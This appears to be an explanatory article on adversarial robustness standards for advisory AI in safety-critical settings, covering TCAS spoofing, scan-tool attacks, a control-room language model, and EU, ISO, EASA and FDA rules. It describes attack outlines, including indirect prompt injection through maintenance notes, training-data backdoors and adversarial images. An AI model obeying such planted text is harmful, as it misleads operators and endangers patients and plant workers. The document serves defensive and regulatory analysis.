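# Adversarial robustness standards for advisory AI components in safety-critical software

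## What an advisory component is and how it can be attacked

An advisory component is a part of a system that gives a warning, rating or recommendation, which a person or other software may accept or reject. Some work inside safety-critical software, whose failure can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. They warn pilots, flag medical scans or suggest settings for a pump. Engineers now build some of them with machine learning, in which a model learns its behaviour from example data instead of following a programmer's rules. Someone can make such a model give a wrong answer by changing its input in the right way, often only slightly. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct output when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have begun to write down how to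 test for it.

In a fully autonomous system, by contrast, the output takes effect without a person approving it first. The same camera model for detecting pedestrians can be advisory if it sounds a chime for the driver, or part of a fully autonomous system if it applies the brakes. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two European standards bodies, covers both because its definition of an AI system includes recommendations and decisions as possible outputs.

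### Three examples

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out whether one of them is getting too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the gap keeps closing, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend, or hold the present vertical speed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls these "recommended escape maneuvers" in its booklet on the system, but in practice they are close to orders. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) points out that pilots must follow them at once, even against an instruction from air traffic control. But pilots still control the aircraft, and they sometimes do not comply. In a near miss over Japan in 2001 and in the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, pilots flew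 opposite to the displayed advisory.

TCAS II runs on rules that engineers wrote, not on a learned model. But it is a useful case because a person decides how to act on its advice, and researchers have watched professional pilots respond to attacks on it.

A hospital tool that flags suspicious scans uses an image model to mark regions of an X-ray that look like disease. A radiologist, who can see the same X-ray, decides what to report.

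Finally, suppose that a language model in the control room of a chemical plant takes in alarms, sensor values and maintenance notes, and suggests to the operator what to do next. An attacker could use indirect prompt injection, which CEN-CENELEC defines as embedding instructions in data, such as a document or a web page, that the system later processes as input.

### Manipulation, noise and wear

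All of these can also go wrong without an attacker. Fog can distort sensor readings, dirt can build up on a lens, and a circuit can fail. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Air Force, groups such causes with deliberate attacks under the heading "AI corruption". The data can also be at fault. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), also from the National Academies, gives the example of a medical imaging system that learned from a university hospital's patients and makes more errors at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

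An attack may do the same harm as an accidental failure, but its probability can't be calculated the same way. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors fail together about once in a million cases, and a safety engineer can rely on that figure. The figure no longer holds if an attacker can fool both sensors with one signal. Similarly, a model that misreads 1 percent of ordinary scans may misread nearly all the scans that an attacker has searched for or constructed.

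Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) complain in *A View from the Cockpit* that safety-oriented design of aircraft electronics deals with random mechanical, electronic or human failure, not with targeted attempts to subvert the system. Conversely, the catalogue of attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. A component can therefore pass a thorough safety assessment with no evidence about attacks.

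Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which of the two happened. On 1 March 2025, over about three hours, pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts about aircraft that neither they nor the tower could see. In a letter to the government, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counted ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings, and relayed the FAA's finding that Secret Service counter-drone equipment had caused them. FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA confirmed a similar account, which also blamed the Navy, when Senator Ted Cruz put it to him. The Secret Service denied testing any such equipment that day, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

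Longo and colleagues think an attack caused the alerts. Of the 110 advisory messages that the aircraft broadcast, 106 placed the phantom intruder at the same altitude, and all of them classed it as an aircraft with an older type of transponder. They then reproduced a matching attack with a certified test set. This shows that an attack could have produced the alerts, but it does not rule out interference. The FAA's explanation rests on an analysis of the radio spectrum, so on the public record interference looks at least as likely. The cause matters for the remedy because better filtering may cure interference, but an attacker can study the filter and work around it.

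### From input to action in five steps

An advisory component's model turns input into advice, which a person or other software receives and may act on. An attacker can intervene at any of these steps, and the attack can also be stopped at any of them. Manipulated advice does harm only if it affects the final action.

With TCAS the input is a radio reply. The system works out the distance $\rho$ to another aircraft from the time $\Delta T$ that the reply takes to come back:

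$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(\Delta T - 3\ \mu s)$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and 3 microseconds is the fixed delay of a transponder. The replies carry no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can send one. A false reply that arrives about 12.7 microseconds early makes an aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres nearer than it is, roughly the shift Longo and colleagues achieved in their test.

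The second step is the model, here the collision logic. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time until the aircraft are closest, and issues an alert if that time is too short. An aircraft 3.8 kilometres away and closing at 125 metres per second will be closest in about 30 seconds. If a false input makes it appear 1.9 kilometres nearer, the logic still divides correctly but gets about 15 seconds. An attacker may also tamper with the model's software or, if the model is learned, plant examples in its training data. Planted examples can give the model a "backdoor", so that it errs whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input.

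An attacker who has broken into the software between the model and the screen can alter or delete the model's advice before anyone sees it, without touching the model. The 2023 National Academies committee considered this kind of ordinary cyber access, whether to the data, the model or the output, the most likely source of trouble.

The pilot then decides whether to follow the advisory. Smith and colleagues put 30 Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator and tried to trigger ten false alerts during each flight. All but one followed the resolution advisories for as long as they left the resolution advisory mode on, so they acted on the early false alerts. Most had worked out that the traffic was not real. The intruders moved oddly, air traffic control could not see them, and some pilots said they normally get at most one resolution advisory a year.

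The last step is the climb or descent itself. It may do no harm if the surrounding sky is empty, but it may also injure people standing in the cabin, or bring the aircraft close to others and set off their alerts too. An attacker with direct access to the flight controls would not need the adviser, and defending against that falls under conventional cybersecurity.

The protection the fourth step gives depends on whether the receiver has an independent view of the facts. The radiologist has one. As NIST explains, a change to an image can be too small for a human to notice and still flip the model's answer, so a tumour hidden from the tool may be plainly visible to the doctor. The control-room operator is worse off if the hidden instruction is in a maintenance note that only the model has read.

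### Four goals of an attacker

An attacker may want to suppress a warning, raise false warnings, change a recommendation, or damage trust so that people ignore good advice. The table gives an example of each.

| Goal | Collision avoidance | Scan tool | Control-room language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress a warning | Deactivate the system by radio | Alter the image so that a tumour goes unmarked | Hidden text tells the model to treat a pressure alarm as a sensor fault |
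| Raise false warnings | Broadcast phantom aircraft | Alter healthy scans so that the tool flags them | Forged log entries lead the model to report a leak |
| Change a recommendation | Place a phantom so that the advice is "descend" where "climb" is right | Move a case from urgent to routine | Hidden text leads the model to suggest the wrong valve |
| Damage trust | Repeat phantom alerts until the crew turn them off | Cause a run of absurd flags | Cause bad suggestions until operators stop looking at them |

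If an attack suppresses the advice, the person has nothing to refuse. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) showed that radio signals can deactivate TCAS as well as trigger its alerts. They ran their attacks on a certified aircraft test system.

False warnings work because people obey alarms. In another of Smith and colleagues' simulator scenarios, a false "Terrain, pull up" alarm sounded just before landing, and 20 of the 30 pilots broke off the approach. A changed recommendation can be harder to detect. In the glideslope scenario, a false radio beam guided pilots towards the far end of the runway, and no alarm sounded. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the first approach, but on average only at 930 feet, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many of them detected the attack from lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high. In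 fog they might not have seen those lights in time.

Damage to users' trust doesn't fit neatly into the usual security categories. NIST sorts attackers' objectives into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs and exposing private information, none of which concerns what users believe. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, does include this goal under *Erode AI Model Integrity*, which covers adversarial inputs that reduce confidence in a system over time. That entry describes the harm as wasted time and money, but in safety-critical work, loss of trust can lead users to ignore a correct warning.

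Aviation engineers worried about this long before anyone worried about attackers. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the FAA and the airlines concluded that the collision-avoidance designs of the day would produce so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that crews would lose confidence in them. Later FAA guidance, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, warns that a crew's delay or reluctance in following a TCAS advisory could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection it provides.

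The simulator flights show how quickly reluctance can set in. Pilots who limited the system to traffic advisories did so after an average of 4.5 resolution advisories. By the end, 26 of the 30 pilots had reduced the alert level, and 11 of those had switched the system off. One pilot called it a "crying wolf" effect. When the crew turn the alerts down or off, the attacker has achieved suppression as well. Smith and colleagues did not measure how often a genuine warning would then have gone unheeded. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

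This goal matters only when someone may refuse the advice. Let $d$ be the share of real dangers in which the component gives the right warning, and $r$ the share of right warnings that the person follows (the reliance rate for right advice). The component then protects people in $d \times r$ of the dangerous cases. With invented figures of $d = 0.95$ and $r = 0.98$, that is 93 percent. If a run of false alarms lowers $r$ to 0.60, protection falls to 57 percent. The model is as accurate as before, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. In a fully autonomous system $r$ is 1 by construction, so an attacker cannot lower it, though the owners might lose patience and withdraw the whole system.

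Taking away pilots' ability to refuse the advice would remove this weakness but create another, because they would have to act on false alarms. Of the ten pilots who continued through the false terrain alarm, seven had recognized that it was false.

### What a threat model contains

Robustness is always relative to a particular attacker, so a test starts from a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

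The attacker wants to achieve one or more of the four goals and to cause harm by doing so. Smith and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who wanted disruption rather than a crash.

NIST distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

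An attacker may be able to change the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs during use. Someone who can slip a page into a plant's maintenance notes can change the inputs and perhaps nothing else.

Cost limits who can attempt these attacks. Smith and colleagues priced a high-end radio set-up at under $15,000 and a basic one with less range at under $3,000. They judged that activists could trigger the false terrain alarm, but thought the full collision-avoidance attack, which has to cover a large area, would most likely come from a nation state.

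People disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. NIST defends white-box testing as a way to see how a model performs in the worst case. A 2023 National Academies committee thought attacks that need unimpeded access to the model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but conceded that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one. That concession seems to weaken the objection a good deal, since keeping a model secret makes it safer but does not make it robust.

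### Laws, standards, reports, guidance and benchmarks

The documents that cover these attacks differ in legal force. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Whether a component that only advises counts as high-risk is a separate legal question. Article 15 does not specify which attacks to test or what result is good enough.

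A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail. Once such a European standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to meet the law. The CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 is meant to do this for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The May 2026 text went out for comment with a warning on its cover that it is not yet a European Standard and may change, so nobody could claim the presumption by following it.

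A technical report presents methods and explanations but sets no requirements for a manufacturer to comply with. The main example is ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI systems. Guidance documents recommend practices that organizations may choose to adopt. NIST, for example, states that its catalogue of attacks is voluntary and does not have the force of law.

A benchmark is a shared test with fixed scoring, which lets people compare models. RobustBench is a benchmark for image models that measures robust accuracy, the share of test cases a model still gets right under a stated attack. The National Academies committee of 2025 noted that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 percent. Whether 70 percent is enough for a tool that a radiologist double-checks also depends on how often the radiologist would catch the tool's errors. Whoever sets the acceptance criterion,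 the test result a component must reach to win approval, needs to know that rate.

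## When a component that only advises counts as safety-relevant

Someone has to decide whether an advisory component falls under safety rules before anyone sets an acceptance criterion for it. Under the main classification schemes, its maker can't establish that it is harmless just by arguing that a person makes the decision. The classification also depends on how much harm wrong advice could do, or on whether the person would have a realistic chance of noticing the error.

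### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI in the electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. The Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is useful here because it classifies AI by its relation to a safety function, which is a function meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, against a particular hazard. The document is a technical report, so it is not binding, and it offers the classification only as an example.

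The usage levels are:

- Level A1: the AI works inside a safety-relevant system and can make decisions automatically.
- Level A2: the AI works inside such a system but cannot make decisions automatically. Diagnostics are the standard example.
- Levels B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while they develop the system. B1 applies if the function they develop can make automated decisions, B2 if it can't.
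- Level C: the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- Level D: the AI is not part of a safety function and has no effect on one, because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour. They might run it in a sandbox, an isolated software environment.

An advisory component seems to belong at A2. That level exempts its maker from few requirements, because they also depend on the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with the existing functional-safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters they chose by hand. Class II is AI that those standards only partly cover, but for which engineers can identify extra design and testing methods that fill the gap. Class III is AI for which they can't identify such methods. Deep-learning models more likely belong in Class II or III.

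When the report came out in 2024, no known set of methods reduced the risk enough for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At Level D, the existing standards apply to every class. Level D is also the only level that allows the model to keep learning during use. A company that wants to sell a large neural network as an adviser therefore has a strong reason to claim Level D.

### Placing the three examples

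The existing standards cover the collision-avoidance system TCAS II as it is, but suppose a manufacturer replaced its rules with a trained neural network. The network's level would depend on what counts as the decision. The pilot would still fly the manoeuvre, which suggests A2. But if the system's function is to choose between "climb" and "descend", the network makes that choice automatically and the level is A1. The level can also change while the model stays the same, since on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory itself while the pilots watch.

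The scan tool fits less well because it only marks images and doesn't control equipment. By analogy, A2 seems right if a hospital lets the tool set aside healthy scans and radiologists read only the rest, because the hospital then relies on it to prevent missed tumours. A hospital that runs the tool as a second check, after the radiologist has written a report, could argue for Level C, which includes AI that clearly adds to risk reduction but whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. That argument holds only while radiologists read scans as carefully as they did without the tool. If they start to rely on it, its failure becomes critical and it belongs at a higher level, even if the software hasn't changed.

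The control-room language model is the hardest component to place, and its placement matters most. Nobody can read its parameters as engineering rules, so it probably belongs in Class III. In that case, its maker could use it under this scheme only at Level D. The maker could point out that the model runs in a sandbox and can't send commands to the valves or the emergency shutdown system.

But a sandboxed model can still influence the operator. The technical report includes non-technical measures and human factors in functional safety, and plants often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. If hidden text leads the model to dismiss a pressure alarm and the operator believes the model, it has affected a safety function through the operator. On this reading, the model can qualify for Level D only if the plant keeps it away from every alarm that the operator has to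 answer.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the maker some support. It suggests adding a system that simulates the outcomes of different decisions to help a human supervisor, and it puts that system at Level C or D. It also warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. For example, a driver who doesn't know that there is black ice may take over from an autonomous car because its caution looks pointless. Presumably the simulator belongs at Level C if a wrong simulation could mislead the supervisor when safety depends on them.

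Level C is the more natural place for a model that suggests ordinary operating settings. The report's example is AI that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to step in. If $\lambda$ is the number of demands per year and $p$ the probability that the safety system fails when needed, then for rare demands the yearly rate of hazardous events is about

$$h = \lambda \, p$$

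In a hypothetical plant, the safety system is needed once in ten years and fails once in 1,000 demands, so a hazardous event happens about once in 10,000 years. If an attacker manipulates the advisory component's suggestions so that they push the plant to its limits once a year, a hazardous event happens about once in 1,000 years, which is ten times as often, even though the attacker hasn't touched the safety system.

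TR 5469 may not cover some advisory components. It takes its priorities from IEC 61508, the main family of functional-safety standards, under which engineers first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and last give information to end users. TR 5469 deals with the second step and offers no method for AI in the other two. A manufacturer could argue that an on-screen warning belongs to the third step, as information for end users. That phrase fits manuals and warning labels better than an alarm that someone must act on within seconds, but the text is unclear on this point.

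The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements but ranks below a full international standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The specification was still being drafted in 2026, and voting on the committee draft of the examples volume, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April that year. A worked example in which a model advises a human operator who controls a valve would do more than another definition to settle when an advisory component counts as safety-relevant.

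### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's demanding requirements, including Article 15, apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers a separate list of uses in Annex III.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some control over whether the component has a safety function, but the wording of its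 manual doesn't affect whether a failure would endanger people or property.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only "non-safety related" aspects of certain functions: helping users, checking quality, automating tasks, adding convenience, and making a product perform better or a service run more efficiently. An adviser that warns of danger doesn't qualify, because its use isn't confined to non-safety matters. Article 6(1b) also overrides the exclusion for AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". The exclusion covers a car's voice assistant that only explains how to pair a phone, but probably not one that also tells the driver whether a red warning light means "stop now" or "carry on to the garage".

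Recital 7, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, is looser because it lists user assistance among the functions that don't count as safety functions, without the qualifier "non-safety related". A manufacturer who relies on the recital takes a risk, because courts can use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them.

The regulation doesn't define "malfunctioning", which leaves open whether the term covers an image model that runs as built but misses a tumour because of an adversarial input. It would be odd to exclude this failure, since the European Union lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the AI-specific risks that the requirements address.

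It is less clear how much weight to give the operator's role. A maker could fairly argue that a wrong suggestion endangers nobody if an operator has to confirm it, but only if the operator has a view of the facts that doesn't depend on the component. The text doesn't specify whether this independence matters.

The scan tool's status doesn't depend on any of this, because the tool is itself a product under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Rule 11 of that regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least. The software is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require outside assessment, which makes the scan tool high-risk under the AI Act. Having a doctor make the final decision doesn't lower the class, because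 the rule already covers software that only informs decisions and bases the class on the harm those decisions could cause.

Aviation is in Section B of Annex I, to which very little of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B as well.

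The control-room model may fall outside both Article 6(1) and Annex III. Annex III covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. Article 6(1) would apply only if the model were part of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, such as certain pressure equipment. If a waterworks installed the same model as a safety component in its control room, Annex III would apply.

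#### The separate exemption in Article 6(3)

Annex III systems have their own exemption, which is easy to confuse with the rule on user assistance. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or only preparing for an assessment that a person will make. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

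A provider who relies on Article 6(3) must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and must also register it. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties. The exemption doesn't apply to the scan tool, which is high-risk under Article 6(1). It probably doesn't cover the waterworks either, because a provider will struggle to show that an adviser poses no significant risk if the adviser's failure would endanger people.

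#### When the rules start to apply

The requirements for high-risk systems apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, were postponed partly because the supporting standards were late.

Older systems come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly after those dates. Under Recital 39, once a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A scan tool that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Retraining the model might count as a significant change, but the recital doesn't mention it. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

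The Commission may also waive individual requirements for some Annex I products if the product's own law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where any waivers apply, so makers of medical devices don't yet know for certain which of the two laws will govern their defences against manipulation.

### Levels and severity classes in aviation

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI by how the system and its user divide the work (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it supports a person who is gathering information, analysing it or deciding. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned collision adviser would be at Level 1 if it only displayed "climb", and at Level 2 if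 it were connected to the autopilot.

Level 1 AI is still safety-relevant. The foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes AI that supports pilots and air traffic controllers as safety-related. By then, EASA was already using its first two concept papers, which contain the guidance for such systems, in certification projects.

The amount of evidence a company must produce also depends on the safety risk and how far people rely on the output. EASA applies this to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that rises with the risk. Suppose a maintenance shop uses AI only to advise an inspector which turbine blades look cracked in photographs. If the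 inspector examines every blade anyway, the AI may need no qualification. If the inspector examines only the blades that the AI flags, the AI needs qualification because the inspector won't see a crack that it misses.

The binding rules are not yet final. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models built with supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based AI, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. It would therefore cover a neural network trained on labelled examples to recommend an escape manoeuvre, but not a language model that reads weather reports and suggests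 a diversion, although both are advisory. The ordinary airworthiness rules would still apply to the language model, but its maker would have no AI specification to follow.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work includes the first notice and not a second. On 3 June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance, a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The draft would extend the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and was open for comment until 12 August.

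#### How misleading information gets a severity class

EASA's levels describe who decides. Aviation engineers grade the consequences separately, using a method that long predates machine learning in the cockpit. Under FAA and EASA guidance for large aeroplanes, they consider what would happen if each function stopped working, and if it gave wrong information without any sign of a fault. They then place the effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers in one of five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

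The class determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software and how rare the failure must be. On average a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

An attitude indicator shows pilots whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level, but it doesn't recommend any action. The FAA's guidance on cockpit displays still classes misleading attitude information as hazardous on one pilot's main display and catastrophic on both pilots' displays, because pilots flying in cloud have little else to go by. An error on only one display is rated one class lower because the other pilot has a correct display to compare it with.

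The same advisory function can fail mildly or severely. If a collision-avoidance system shuts down and alerts the crew, they can still rely on air traffic control and their own eyesight. If it issues an instruction to descend towards another aircraft, they may comply within seconds. Accidental faults produce either kind of failure by chance, but an attacker can try to cause the severe kind, so the permitted failure rates don't cover attacks. EASA addresses attacks through separate security objectives.

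### Decision-support software under US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
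2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations when they decide about an individual patient.

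The scan tool fails the first condition, so it would still be a device even if a radiologist checked every mark against the X-ray. FDA regulations put software that marks suspicious regions and software that moves urgent scans up the queue in Class II, the middle of three risk classes.

FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, interprets the conditions to mean that software for time-critical decisions is a device, even if it doesn't analyze images, because a doctor who has minutes to treat a suspected stroke can't work through the reasons for a recommendation. TCAS would fail a similar test, since pilots have only seconds to respond to its advisories.

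So that a doctor can independently review a recommendation, the FDA wants the software's maker to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how its logic works and what data was used to develop and validate it. The doctor should also be able to see what was missing or unusual in the patient's data. A maker can do all this for a dosing formula, but with a large neural network, the doctor can learn little from a description of the method about why it chose this drug for this patient.

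The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

None of the four conditions concerns how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt someone. The FDA can still bring a particular software function back under device law if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first issue a formal order. In doing so, it must consider, among other things, how likely and severe the harm would be and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the advice.

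Independent review is less reliable against an attacker than against honest mistakes. Suppose a language model reads patients' records and suggests drugs, and someone has hidden an instruction in a referral letter. If the software shows its reasons and links them to the letter, an attentive doctor may spot the problem. But if the instruction makes the model leave out a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, the doctor has no recommendation to review. If the software meets the four conditions, the FDA's cybersecurity requirements for medical devices don't apply to it, so a hospital that wants evidence of adversarial robustness has to ask for it in the purchase contract.

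The schemes treat the word "advisory" as follows.

| Scheme | What changes if the component only advises | What can bring in stricter requirements anyway |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Level A2 instead of A1, if the component is part of a safety-relevant system | Any effect on a safety function rules out Level D, arguably even an effect through an operator |
| AI Act, products under Annex I | Nothing, unless the assistance has no bearing on safety | A failure that would endanger health or safety |
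| AI Act, uses under Annex III | The system may qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption | A significant risk of harm, or profiling of people |
| EASA's AI levels | Level 1 instead of 2 or 3 | A high safety risk, or heavy reliance on unverified output |
| Aviation severity classes | Nothing | The effect of losing the information or of believing it when it is wrong |
| US device law | The software may fall outside device law altogether | Analysis of images or signals, urgent decisions, reasons that the professional can't review, or an FDA order |

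## What the standards ask for on adversarial robustness

No law or standard now in force sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate (the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the output they wanted). Most of the documents instead require or advise makers to identify possible attacks, take measures against them, run tests and justify the result in writing. They make few exceptions for components that only advise.

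The table lists the main documents. ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications.

| Document | Status | Minimum score against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but its requirements don't apply yet | None |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, May 2026 | An "appropriate" level, with a clause on acceptance criteria |
| prEN 18229-5, robustness | Project begun in August 2026 | No draft yet |
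| ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 and 2 | Published, voluntary | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 3 | Draft, December 2025 | The user sets it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and TR 104 066 | Published, voluntary | None |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025, voluntary | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, voluntary | None |
| EASA's security rule for large aeroplanes | Binding in certification | None |
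| EASA's AI objectives | Guidance | None |
| US device law on cybersecurity | Binding, with non-binding FDA guidance | None |

### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

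Paragraph 5 requires the provider to defend the system against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities, with defences that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The provider must keep evidence of all this. The technical documentation must describe the cybersecurity measures and the tests, and include signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A hospital could read how well a scan tool resists attack before buying it. But since each provider chooses its own metric, the hospital can compare two tools only if their makers ran similar attacks.

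Article 15 does not relax its requirements for systems that only give recommendations. Article 14, on human oversight, is stricter for them in one respect. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

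### Where adversarial examples belong

The Act names adversarial examples only in paragraph 5, as a cybersecurity matter. The proposal published by BSI that started work on prEN 18282 also places them under cybersecurity.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3 of the 24029 series, counts adversarial robustness as a form of in-domain robustness, meaning how a model performs under unusual conditions within its intended use. The same category covers background noise in a speech recording. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the AI Act's planned robustness standards, defines robustness by what should stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand, so an attacker's change to an image would count as one such disturbance.

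The classification of adversarial examples affects which evidence a provider needs. prEN 18282 supports only paragraph 5, so a provider who followed it might still have work to do if adversarial examples also count as a robustness matter. The required effort differs too, since "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter than measures appropriate to the risks.

The label also matters under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, if the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. This rule doesn't apply to the robustness requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, from Digital Policy Alert, records that a related provision, added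 to the AI Act in 2026, became applicable on 2 August. A company that sells a control-room model to a waterworks might be able to rely on the rule, but the maker of a scan tool can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices.

Paragraph 5 covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and it may be impossible to tell whether such an attempt occurred. Suppose a learned adviser gave the kind of false alerts that pilots received near Washington in March 2025. Paragraph 5 would apply if an attacker sent the signals, but paragraph 4 would apply if someone's radio equipment interfered by accident, even though the signals and the advice could be identical. It is also unclear whether paragraph 5 covers an employee who falsifies a plant's logs to hide a mistake, because the plant may well have authorised that person to edit them.

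Adversarial examples seem to fit better under the Act's cybersecurity requirements, which list them by name. But Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", doesn't mention cybersecurity. A strict reading of that provision might therefore exclude the attacks for which researchers have built the most benchmarks. A provider can avoid most of the problem by running one set of attack tests and using the results as evidence under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs.

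### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

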